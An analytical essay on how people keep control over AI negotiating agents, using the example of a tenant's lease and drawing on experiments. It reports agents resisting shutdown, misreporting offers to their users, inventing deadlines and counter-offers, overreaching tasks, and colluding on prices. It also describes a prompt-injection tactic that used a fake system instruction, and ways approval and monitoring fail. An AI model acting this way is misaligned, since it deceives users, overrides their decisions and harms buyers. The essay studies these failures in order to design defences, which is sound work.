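
The results of such tests aren't entirely reassuring. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models resisted shutdown to finish a task, in one study against explicit instructions.

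Those experiments don't show how often a shopping or letting agent would ignore its user, and newer models may behave differently. The haggling experiments are closer to Ana's case and found a milder version of the same problem, with models sometimes going over a budget stated in their prompt.

It seems reasonable to let a model decide whether to ask optional questions, such as whether Ana would prefer A or B, because a missed question usually costs her only a little money. For steps that need her approval, code outside the model should hold back the signature or payment until she approves. If the agent fails to ask, or ignores her refusal, it still can't sign the lease.

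## Can a person judge the deals an agent brings back?

Even if code holds back the signature until Ana approves, she can still approve a bad lease. The safeguard depends on whether she can tell a good deal from a bad one and is still paying attention when a bad one arrives, and recent experiments give reasons to doubt both.

### Advisor, Coach or Delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how people bargain when they have different amounts of control over the same AI model. They had 243 people trade coloured chips online in groups of three. Each player had a private money value for each colour. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two separately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the program picked one of them at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players who gained more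 value earned a larger bonus.

Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Advisor recommended an offer or a reply, which the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't veto the move. In every game, players decided each turn whether to use the help.

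When Zhu and colleagues asked people which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. But groups gained noticeably more only when they had access to the Delegate. The researchers measured gains as a share of the most a group could have earned. Groups without AI had averaged 53.7% in an earlier study. Access to the Delegate added 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. The Delegate's result is still uncertain. If access had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). Correcting for the three comparisons raises that figure to about 10%.

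They attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players with an Advisor changed 29% of the offers they requested from it, making the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5% of players revised an offer after hearing from the Coach. When accepting or declining offers, players kept their first decision 96% of the time, even if the Coach recommended the opposite.

The filter probably explains less than the paper claims. Accepted offers that players made with the Advisor's help were worth an average of 3.20 to the two traders combined, close to the 3.29 for the Delegate's offers, and there were about as many of them (158 against 160). The large difference was in trades that people proposed without any help, which averaged 3.11 in Delegate games but only 2.68 in Advisor games. These trades account for almost 90% of the difference in total gains between the two kinds of game, and no one produced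 them by filtering an AI suggestion. The researchers think the Delegate's good offers may have improved everyone else's.

Zhu and colleagues also found that players who never let the Delegate make an offer gained 21.6% more in Delegate games than people had in the earlier study. This suggests that people without an agent may benefit when others use one, but players chose for themselves whether to use the Delegate, so the better bargainers may have preferred to play alone. The result also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). Advisor games contained about as many good AI offers, yet players who made their own offers in them gained nothing extra. The researchers therefore suspect that self-selection explains at least part of the gain.

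Two features of the experiment favoured the Delegate. Each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took more than ten seconds to respond, so players with an Advisor or a Coach had to consider its advice in a hurry. More importantly, the researchers had assigned each player's values, so the agent knew exactly what its user wanted. Real agents know much less about their users, as the book rankings in Project Swap showed. When Ana changes her agent's offer, she may be correcting the agent's mistake about her cat. The game also left out free conversation and later dealings between the players, in which cautious and even swaps might have built trust.

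The experiment suggests that people can make a well-informed agent's offers worse by editing them, but it gives Ana little reason to let a badly informed agent sign deals for her.

### Deals that nobody reviewed

In December 2025, Anthropic ran an office market called Project Deal, in which AI agents negotiated for 69 employees. Once the interviews were over, the employees couldn't steer their agents, and the agents never asked them about an offer or a final price. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000.

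Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

The stronger model got better terms. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller than a Haiku agent, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was only $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

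Participants didn't seem to notice a difference between the deals made by Opus and Haiku agents. After the trading, Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets without revealing which one was real or how the markets differed. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily have come from chance (p = 0.345).

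That doesn't prove that people can't recognise a weak agent. With only 28 people, a split of at least 20 to 8 was needed to pass the usual test of significance. Fairness is also a different question from whether an agent did its job well. A seller can honestly call $38 fair for a broken bike, even though a better agent would have got her $65. But these participants could see what another agent had achieved with the same goods, whereas a seller in an ordinary market would see only the $38. Telling her agent to negotiate aggressively probably wouldn't have helped her either, since such instructions had no clear effect on sales or purchase prices.

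The duplicate snowboard was a different kind of mistake, one the buyer would have spotted at once if his agent had asked him before closing the deal. It is much easier for people to notice that a deal doesn't fit their lives than to notice that the price could have been better. Of the participants Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but the company added in a footnote that the set-up doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.

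### When the agent describes its own deal

Ana may also have to rely on her agent's account of the talks. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between agents for *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, using seven games and eight models. In half of them, one agent had a user, played by another language model, who briefed it, answered its questions and had to consent to the deal. The user couldn't see the messages between the agents. In the other half, the agents had a written description of what their users wanted and nobody to consult.

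The user's involvement raised the average payout by 13.7%. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave guidance at the start and then said nothing useful, and it disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gains were largest in games about a single price or a split of money. The user made no significant difference in two games that resembled chip trading, where the players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. The results therefore do not necessarily contradict those of the chip game, where human involvement seemed to hold the agents back. The user was a capable model, so an ordinary person might add less.

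However, in 14.3% of the negotiations with a user, the agent misled or pressured its user at least once, according to another model that read both conversations. Most of these cases were misreports. For example, one agent told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Another pushed its user to accept by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said. Some agents claimed to have sent counter-offers that they hadn't sent.

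The rate was 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which also got worse prices in Project Deal. Agents that misled their users didn't earn more, so Pan and colleagues regard the behaviour as a failure rather than a bargaining tactic. The users were simulated, and agents may behave differently with real ones. But if Ana's screen shows €1,220 and the lease is for €1,260, it hardly matters to her whether the agent misled her on purpose.

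### Why people stop checking

Even accurate approval requests don't help if nobody reads them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion, or overlook its mistakes, because it came from a machine. It can affect even the first request, before fatigue has built up over many requests.

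The best figures come from programming, where agents ask for permission far more often than a negotiating agent would. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% the company gave earlier. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a stricter test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one of the permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

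Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for beginners, so some of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. (Products that approve automatically without making it obvious are a separate problem.)

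Anthropic used its results to justify replacing manual approval, by default, with a second model that checks each action. That model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own code was at risk. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had overstepped, the automatic check missed 17%. The company warned then that the check was no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. The check also only looks for harmful actions, so it wouldn't help Ana judge whether €1,300 is a good rent for the flat.

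People outside programming also approve many of an agent's requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a simulated day in which 113 people supervised an agent. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which overreached by going beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to review every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. A second group saw only ten requests, because a model had cleared the routine ones, but approved 46% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote their own rules and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that those rules sent back to them.

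Some participants may have just wanted the lounge pass, and no real money or messages were at stake. Still, the second group answered far fewer questions than the first and didn't answer them more carefully. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a person is stopping.

### Two hundred deals or twenty

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents bring back 200 deals in a week, and four of them are bad. A manager who reads all 200 and catches 60% of the bad ones finds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 of them on average. Now suppose a program shows her only the 20 riskiest deals, which include three of the bad ones. With more time for each deal, she catches 90% of those three and finds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, slightly more than before, while reading a tenth as many deals.

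*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about agents in general. A system that refers 500 actions a day to a human reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, because each referral uses some of the reviewer's attention. The paper's results come from modelling, not from a study of human reviewers.

The shortlist is better if the share of all bad deals that are on it, multiplied by the manager's catch rate on the shortlist, exceeds her catch rate on the full pile. In the example, that is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 against 0.6. A small change in any of these three rates could reverse the result.

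| Change to the example | Bad deals found in all 200 | Bad deals found in the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| The shortlist contains only two of the bad deals | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| The extra time doesn't improve her catch rate | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| She already catches 75% when she reads everything | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The third row is a real possibility, given how little the shorter list of requests helped in Yan's experiment.

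Counting bad deals also leaves out how much each one would cost. Suppose the three bad deals on the shortlist would cost the company €100 each, and the one the program missed would cost €5,000. Reading everything then saves 0.6 × €5,300 = €3,180 on average, while reading the shortlist saves 0.9 × €300 = €270. A program that ranks deals should therefore give a lot of weight to how much the company could lose, even if a loss seems unlikely.

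The manager may also catch fewer bad deals than in the example. If she did only as well as Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of the bad deals among the first 50 and 5% after that, she would find on average about 0.3 of the four bad deals in the full pile and 0.5 with the shortlist. The shortlist would still be better, but she would miss most of the bad deals either way.

The agent that negotiated the deals shouldn't choose the shortlist for a person to review, because a deal it misunderstood will look safe to it. Ordinary code can instead rank deals by value, by how close they come to a limit and by whether they contain unfamiliar clauses.

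### What an approval request should show

Ana has one lease to consider instead of 200, so the content of the request matters more to her than the frequency of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports from users of AI agents and found 31 in which an approval prompt was uninformative. Typically the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A user who approves a routine-looking script, for instance, authorises whatever code is inside it.

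People seem to judge requests better when they can understand them as a whole. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they want something done differently, but that is also a kind of control, and Ana needs it when she reads a lease.

For her, a useful request might contain the following, again with invented details.

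| Part of the request | What Ana sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The terms | €1,220 a month for 24 months, with a deposit of €2,440 | The lease she would sign |
| Alternatives refused | €1,300 a month for 12 months, which the agent turned down on Tuesday | The saved messages between the agents |
| Departures from the mandate | Weekly work in the garden, which her mandate doesn't mention | A program that compares the lease with her mandate |
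| What becomes irreversible | She can't leave during the first 24 months | The clause on ending the lease, shown in full |

The terms have to come from the lease itself because of the misreporting that Pan and colleagues found. A summary still helps if the lease is 20 pages long, but Ana should be able to open the clause that each line summarizes.

Seeing the offers her agent refused is Ana's best protection against it misunderstanding her priorities. If she sees that it turned down a one-year lease for €80 more a month, she can tell it that she would have preferred that one. But the refused offers won't reveal weak bargaining. The Haiku agent that sold the bike for $38, for example, may never have had a better offer to report. To judge the rent itself, Ana needs an outside comparison, such as recent rents for similar flats nearby.

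A list of departures from the mandate saves her from remembering what she wrote in it. The list should also include subjects the mandate doesn't cover, such as the garden.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts in coding tools could show whether the user can recover from an action, which is close to the last row. In a negotiation, the prompt should also cover any information that approval would release. If approving the lease means sending Ana's payslips to the landlord's agent, the request should show that.

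Ana also needs to be able to answer with more than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have moved towards systems that pause before important actions, present the information in a structured form and continue only after a recorded decision. One of its examples is Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so that the person can change the details or add context first. If the agent handed control back, Ana could reply that she wants the flat for 12 months and without the garden.

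It is less clear whether the request should recommend an answer. A recommendation saves time but can cause automation bias. Ana could avoid this by deciding before she sees the agent's advice, but people who do that may ignore good advice, as the players with a Coach mostly did. Leaving out the recommendation isn't enough to make people careful, either, since Yan's prompts didn't contain one and still got careless answers. For a lease, it seems sensible to show the terms first, then the recommendation and the strongest reason to refuse.

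Finally, Ana's approval should count only for the deal in front of her. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or time pressure, so a tool shouldn't take them as proof that the user wants the same decision in future. Even if Ana has accepted three small changes to the move-in date, her agent still needs her permission to make a fourth.

### Veto windows

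Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise between the Advisor and the Delegate. The agent's move would wait in a queue with its reasons, then go ahead unless the user vetoed it in time. This is level 6 on the 1978 scale. They haven't tested the idea, and they warn that users who feel they must check every move will lose the benefit of delegating.

A veto window treats silence as approval, so it suits steps Ana could accept even if she never saw the notice, such as a counter-offer of €1,230 that still needs her signature. It doesn't suit the signature itself, because she might be asleep or on a plane when the time runs out.

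The length of the window should depend on when she normally reads her messages. If she teaches until four, a ten-minute window at noon gives her no control. A program, rather than the agent, also has to keep time, because an agent may invent a deadline. In one negotiation that Pan and colleagues examined, the agent was supposed to get its user's consent before finalising the deal. Instead, it told her that it would finalise the deal unless she objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

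If a company makes 200 deals a week, its manager will tire of reviewing them whether she receives approval requests or notices. Notices are riskier because a deal goes through if she ignores one, whereas ignoring a request stops the deal. The company would do better to require her approval for the 20 riskiest deals and give her a day or so to object to the rest, provided it can cancel those cheaply afterwards.

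### Audits after the deal

An audit comes too late to prevent a bad deal, but it can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single deal. It requires a complete record of the messages, offers and approvals, stored where the agent can't edit it.

In the example with 200 deals, one bad deal remains among the 180 that the manager doesn't read. If she also checks 20 of those at random, she has a one in nine chance of picking it. Over ten such weeks, the chance that she picks at least one bad deal is about 69%. This is slow, and she still has to recognise the deal as bad. But she can learn from it what kind of deal the program overlooks and change how it chooses the 20 it gives her to read.

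The reviewers need checking too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. It also recommends moving reviewers between tasks before they tire, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when the output is approved. For example, a buyer whose bonus depends on the number of contracts signed shouldn't review them.

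Even a careful audit of individual deals probably wouldn't have exposed the weaker agents in Project Deal. Anthropic found the price difference because it could compare 782 completed deals across parallel markets in which the same people had offered the same goods. A large company could make a similar comparison by giving some of its negotiations to a second model. Ana signs a lease once every few years, so she would need somebody else, perhaps a consumer organisation, to compare the agents that tenants use.

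## What can the other side's agent do to a person's control?

Anyone comparing tenants' agents also needs to know how they cope with a determined opponent. The landlord's agent can mislead Ana's agent, hurry it, and sometimes give it new instructions. It can harm her without pushing the rent above €1,400, because any rent up to that figure passes the check on her signature.

### What one leaked figure costs

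Suppose the landlord makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. His floor is €1,150, and he thinks a tenant's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from €1,200 to €1,500 (all these figures are invented). If he asks for a rent p in that range, the chance that the tenant can afford it is (1,500 − p) / 300, so his average gain is

(p − 1,150) × (1,500 − p) / 300

This is largest at €1,325, halfway between €1,150 and €1,500. About 58% of tenants would accept that amount, including Ana, who would pay €75 less than her limit.

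Now suppose the landlord's agent gets a figure out of Ana's agent, believes it is her limit and asks for €10 less.

| What the landlord's agent learns | Rent it asks for | Cost to Ana over a year, compared with no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €1,325 | |
| Her true limit of €1,400 | €1,390 | €780 more |
| Her agent's target of €1,250 | €1,240 | €1,020 less |

In the last row, her agent knows only its target, and a separate program holds her real limit. This works as long as the landlord mistakes the target for her limit. Once landlords realise that agents are given targets, they will probably ask for more than the figure they hear.

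A leak can help some tenants. Someone with a limit of €1,250 wouldn't rent a flat at €1,325, but a landlord who knew her limit might offer it to her for €1,240. She would pay only €10 a month less than her limit, and he would keep the rest of the gain.

The other side can often get private information just by asking for it. In the haggling experiments with budgets, some models told the seller their budget when the seller asked, and Muse reportedly gave a stranger Robb's address in a deal over a CA$15 keyboard.

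### Planted instructions

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the counterpart's messages as text, and it can't always tell which to obey. In a prompt injection attack, the counterpart exploits this by sending a message that looks like an instruction from the user or the system, which the model may follow. Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, but developers design language models to follow instructions.

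One agent used the tactic with great success in a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025 (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). The researchers recruited 278 people, including students, academics and practitioners, through LinkedIn and negotiation courses to write the agents' prompts. Over a preliminary round and a final, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

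In the final, every agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Haggling over the chair only divides a fixed gain between buyer and seller, but the contracts covered several issues, so the agents could also create value through logrolling (giving way on less important issues in return for gains on more important ones).

According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the successful injector, Inject+Voss, sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their planned offers, including the final one, and falsely promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see their answers. If a counterpart later proposed worse terms than those it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked a question that the negotiation trainer Chris Voss recommends, "How am I supposed to do that?", and the counterpart then reconsidered.

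Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value. But it ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its counterparts were, which lowered its overall ranking because the organisers also counted satisfaction. A landlord who lets a flat once every few years may not care how Ana's agent rates him. The satisfaction scores came from AI agents, whose ratings correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings in a separate check.

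The competition shows that prompt injection can work in a negotiation, but not how often, because Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test such tactics systematically. Newer models may also be harder to fool.

### What warmth and dominance did

Vaccaro and colleagues were mainly interested in personality. They had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (pursuing one's own interests forcefully).

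| | In all negotiations | When the agents reached a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer agents | Created more value and claimed more for themselves | Created no more value than others, and earned fewer points on the contracts |
| More dominant agents | Claimed more on the chair | Claimed more on the chair and earned more points on the contracts |

Warm agents did well overall because they reached more deals, not because they got better terms. Dominant agents got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal. Counterparts repeatedly walked away from an agent called The Art of the Deal, which was prompted to be ruthless. These findings are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways.

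The right balance for Ana depends on her alternatives. If she has two other flats in view, her agent can risk a breakdown in the talks to get a lower rent. If she has none, a breakdown would hurt her more, and the landlord's agent can take advantage of that. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. In a city with few flats, the tenant is usually the side with very poor alternatives.

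A friendly counterpart can be harmful too. The prompt for an agent called Therapist 2.0 instructed it to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned from listening to get as much value as it could. The agent was good at reaching deals and at claiming value. If the landlord's agent kindly asks Ana's agent why she is moving, the answer may reveal how urgently she needs the flat.

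### The advantage of answering first

A counterpart can also benefit from being quick. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, where customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor and businesses' agents make them offers. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models.

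Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first in some conditions. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where agents chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The strongest models did not favor businesses at the top of the search results, so with those models businesses gained their advantage by replying early.

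Taking the first of three equally good offers does no harm, so these rates don't show how much the customers lost. Another experiment suggests they may have lost a lot. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and accepted early offers from them.

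Ana can guard against this with ordinary code that blocks any acceptance until three offers have arrived or until Tuesday evening. She would lose any good offer that expires sooner.

### False claims, deadlines and habits

In the same market, some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, some spread alarm about their competitors, and some planted instructions in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Those two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. So the choice of model affects how easily others can deceive an agent, as well as how well it bargains.

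Agents also invent claims themselves. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has models run rival vending machines in a simulation. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that in one such test, Claude Opus 5 falsely told suppliers that competitors had quoted it lower prices. Dir.bg's *Урок по икономика* reports that in an earlier version of the test, GPT-5.1 was too trusting and made an advance payment to a supplier that turned out to be bankrupt.

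The equivalent for Ana would be a message that another tenant has offered €1,380. Her agent usually can't check that. It could ask for proof, or ignore the claim and keep bargaining, but if the other tenant exists, Ana may lose the flat.

A deadline can also be false, and it affects control more directly. If the landlord's agent demands an answer within five minutes while Ana is teaching, her agent must either decide without her or let the offer go. Either way, the landlord's agent has effectively excluded her from the decision without overruling her.

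The other side can also exploit a model's habits. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four leading language models. People adapted to the situation, while the models tended to fix on one extreme of the range of possible agreements, however strong their position was. An agent with a strong position may therefore fail to use it. A letting company can find such habits by rehearsing thousands of negotiations against the model its tenants use. Ana can't do the same with the company's agent unless she knows its model and instructions.

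### Agents that get on too well

People can lose out when agents working for competing sellers cooperate, as well as when the other side's agent is hostile.

Explicit collusion is an agreement among sellers to keep prices high. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high without an agreement, because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it cuts its price.

Suppose two letting companies have similar flats and a floor of €1,150. Each week one new tenant arrives who would pay up to €1,400. She takes the cheaper flat, or picks one at random if the rents are equal. If both companies ask for €1,400, each gains €250 half the time, or €125 a week on average. If one company asks for €1,390 instead, it gets that week's tenant and gains €240. But if its rival then drops to €1,150 for good, the company can gain nothing in later weeks.

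Undercutting therefore brings €240 once, while holding the price brings an average of €125 for every week the market lasts. If the market has probability q of lasting another week, holding the price is worth €125 / (1 − q), which exceeds €240 once q is above about 48%. With five companies, each gains only €50 a week on average, and q has to be above about 79%. More competitors make collusion harder, but faster software makes it easier, because an agent that matches a price cut within seconds leaves its rival hardly any time to profit from the cut.

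Simple pricing programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes a study in which algorithms consistently learned to do this. They kept prices high by punishing deviations for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation.

Language models can also collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, among other problems, in experiments with groups of Claude agents. According to The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026), agents in the pricing games coordinated around price floors even after the researchers had removed direct communication. 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, adds that they did this through public signals. It also notes that agents built on the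 same model tend to make the same choices, which would make it easier for each to predict the others.

In Andon Labs' vending machine tests, the agents could email each other, and they colluded explicitly. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink, then immediately charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements over the simulated year, Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its competitors, and the price of a bottle of water rose to $3. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, quotes similar messages between sellers, including one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro urged the others to "stay firm and not undercut".

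These were simulations, and Andon Labs had told its agents to maximise profit and beat the competition, so the results aren't evidence that agents already fix prices in real markets. The broken agreements also show that explicit collusion can collapse quickly, which is good for buyers. Still, Clubic reports that several firms told the French competition authority they feared collusion if agents come to negotiate prices with each other.

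Human approval does little to stop agents from coordinating on rent. Suppose the agents of three landlords all arrive at €1,400 for flats that would have cost €1,250 under competition. Each landlord sees a lease €250 above his floor and within his mandate, so he approves it. He may not know that the agents coordinated, and his own lease contains no sign of it. Ana's approval doesn't protect her much either. She can refuse, but the next flat costs the same, and the rent looks normal compared with similar flats nearby.

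Someone who can see many landlords' prices over time, such as a competition authority, has a better chance of noticing collusion. Landlords could also stop their agents from messaging each other, which would make explicit collusion harder. It wouldn't stop tacit collusion, because landlords have to advertise rents and competitors can read the ads.

### Defences and their limits

The other side's agent can't use planted instructions to get Ana's €1,400 limit from her agent if the limit is stored only in a separate program. The model that writes the messages also shouldn't have access to her payslips or old emails, because it might work out the limit from them and pass it on.

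The program itself can still reveal the limit. If it answers yes or no to every rent that the landlord's agent suggests, five answers can narrow a range of €250 to about €8. If it automatically accepts any rent within the limit, the landlord's agent can start at €1,500 and lower the rent by €10 at a time until the program accepts €1,400. So the program should only be able to block a deal, and it should check only terms that the agent has already negotiated towards its own target. Cognizant's arbiter hides both sides' limits from the agents, though its price can reveal them afterwards.

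A developer can also separate the counterpart's messages from the part of the agent that makes decisions. One model reads the messages and enters the rent, length and dates in a form. Another model receives only the form and decides how to reply. A planted instruction might still fool the first model, but that model can't accept an offer and isn't given Ana's preferences. It could still misreport the rent, so code also has to check the final lease. The separation doesn't stop lies, because the first model can enter a false deadline from the counterpart in the form.

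If both sides exchange only structured offers, neither can plant instructions in free text, but a single free-text field removes that protection. Offers in the Magentic Marketplace listed only items, quantities and prices, but the businesses put false claims and planted instructions in their descriptions of themselves. Structured offers also make it harder to find a better deal. In the MIT competition, agents that asked more questions and used more positive language reached more deals and created more value. Structured offers therefore suit booking a hotel night better than renting a flat. An agent that can only fill in fields for rent and length can't ask the landlord why he prefers a two-year lease, or suggest that he might accept one year if Ana found the next tenant.

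Authenticated delegation can show Ana's agent that it is dealing with the landlord's real agent, not a fraudster's. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic is considering signed documents that would also verify the user's objectives and the rules the agent must follow. These documents should leave out private limits, since including Ana's full instructions would reveal her €1,400 limit to the landlord. A verified landlord can also still lie about having another interested tenant. A signed certificate from whoever grants an award or a licence would be more useful against fake credentials, because the agent could check the claim itself.

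Finally, both agents could sign every message and keep identical records. Ana could then prove that the landlord's agent had claimed to have an offer of €1,380, and ask to see the offer. The Mint column *Agentic AI can run amok* calls for records of who deployed which agents, so that courts can establish who is liable. But these records show only what the agents wrote, and Ana may not discover a lie until she has moved in.

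The shared record should contain the messages but not either agent's private reasoning. NegoMate, the overall winner of the MIT competition, worked out its limits and strategy before each negotiation and was instructed to hide them from its counterparts, so sharing its reasoning would have revealed them. Access to the record matters too. It could help an investigator detect collusion, but if every competing landlord in the street could read it, it could also help them collude, because each would know at once when another had lowered the rent.

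## Does keeping the last word help or hurt in bargaining?

Ana's control over her agent protects her from bad terms, but it can also affect the terms she gets. If the landlord's agent knows she has to approve the lease, it may offer a lower rent to win her approval, or ask for a higher one to cover the risk that she refuses.

### Tied hands

Suppose the two agents always settle halfway between the two sides' limits, as Cognizant's arbiter does. With limits of €1,400 and €1,150, the rent is €1,275. Now suppose Ana won't approve any rent above €1,300, and the landlord's agent knows this. The range shrinks to €1,150 to €1,300 and the rent falls to €1,225, so Ana saves €50 a month by giving up the option to pay more than €1,300.

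In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain power over an opponent by binding themselves. In his example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can get at most $16,000, unless he pays the third party to cancel it.

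An agent with fixed instructions can have the same effect. Schelling imagines a buyer whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, so the seller has nobody to persuade. Ana can still be persuaded, because she can answer a text message. Having the last word strengthens her agent's position by letting her refuse a lease. But it also lets her approve a higher rent than she first named, which weakens that position because the landlord's agent can hold out for €1,350 and hope she gives in.

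Narrow authority can protect a principal too. Schelling describes trade negotiators who may discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars, so another country can't win concessions by threatening to raise some other tariff. Similarly, if Ana's agent can discuss only the new flat, a landlord who also owns her current one can't win concessions by threatening to keep her deposit.

A limit on a single figure is easier to get around. The landlord's agent could ask for €1,300 in rent plus €60 a month for furniture, and Ana might persuade herself that this respects her limit. Schelling observed that new subjects weaken a negotiator's commitment by providing an excuse to give way. Ana's limit should therefore cover everything she would pay each month.

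Ana can lose the flat even if her limit is well drafted. Suppose the landlord would accept no less than €1,320 a month. He and Ana could have agreed on €1,360, leaving each of them €40 a month better off than with no deal. Her €1,300 limit prevents any deal, so together they lose €80 a month.

Suppose Ana thinks the floor is either €1,150 or €1,320. The lower limit gains her €50 a month if the floor is €1,150 and costs her €40 a month if it is €1,320. She gains on average if the probability that the floor is €1,150 is above 40 / (50 + 40), or about 44%.

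The agent also has to hold firm. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that developers train general-purpose assistants for objectives that don't suit negotiation, which requires clear limits and a willingness to reject a deal or prolong the talks. Schelling noted that human negotiators have a similar weakness if their pay depends more on reaching an agreement than on its terms. An enforced limit helps in both cases.

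### Deals that must also pass at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then people at home decide whether to accept it. Putnam called this acceptance ratification, whether it is a vote in parliament or a trade union's cooperation. The win-set is the set of agreements that people at home would ratify. Ana's win-set is the set of leases she would approve.

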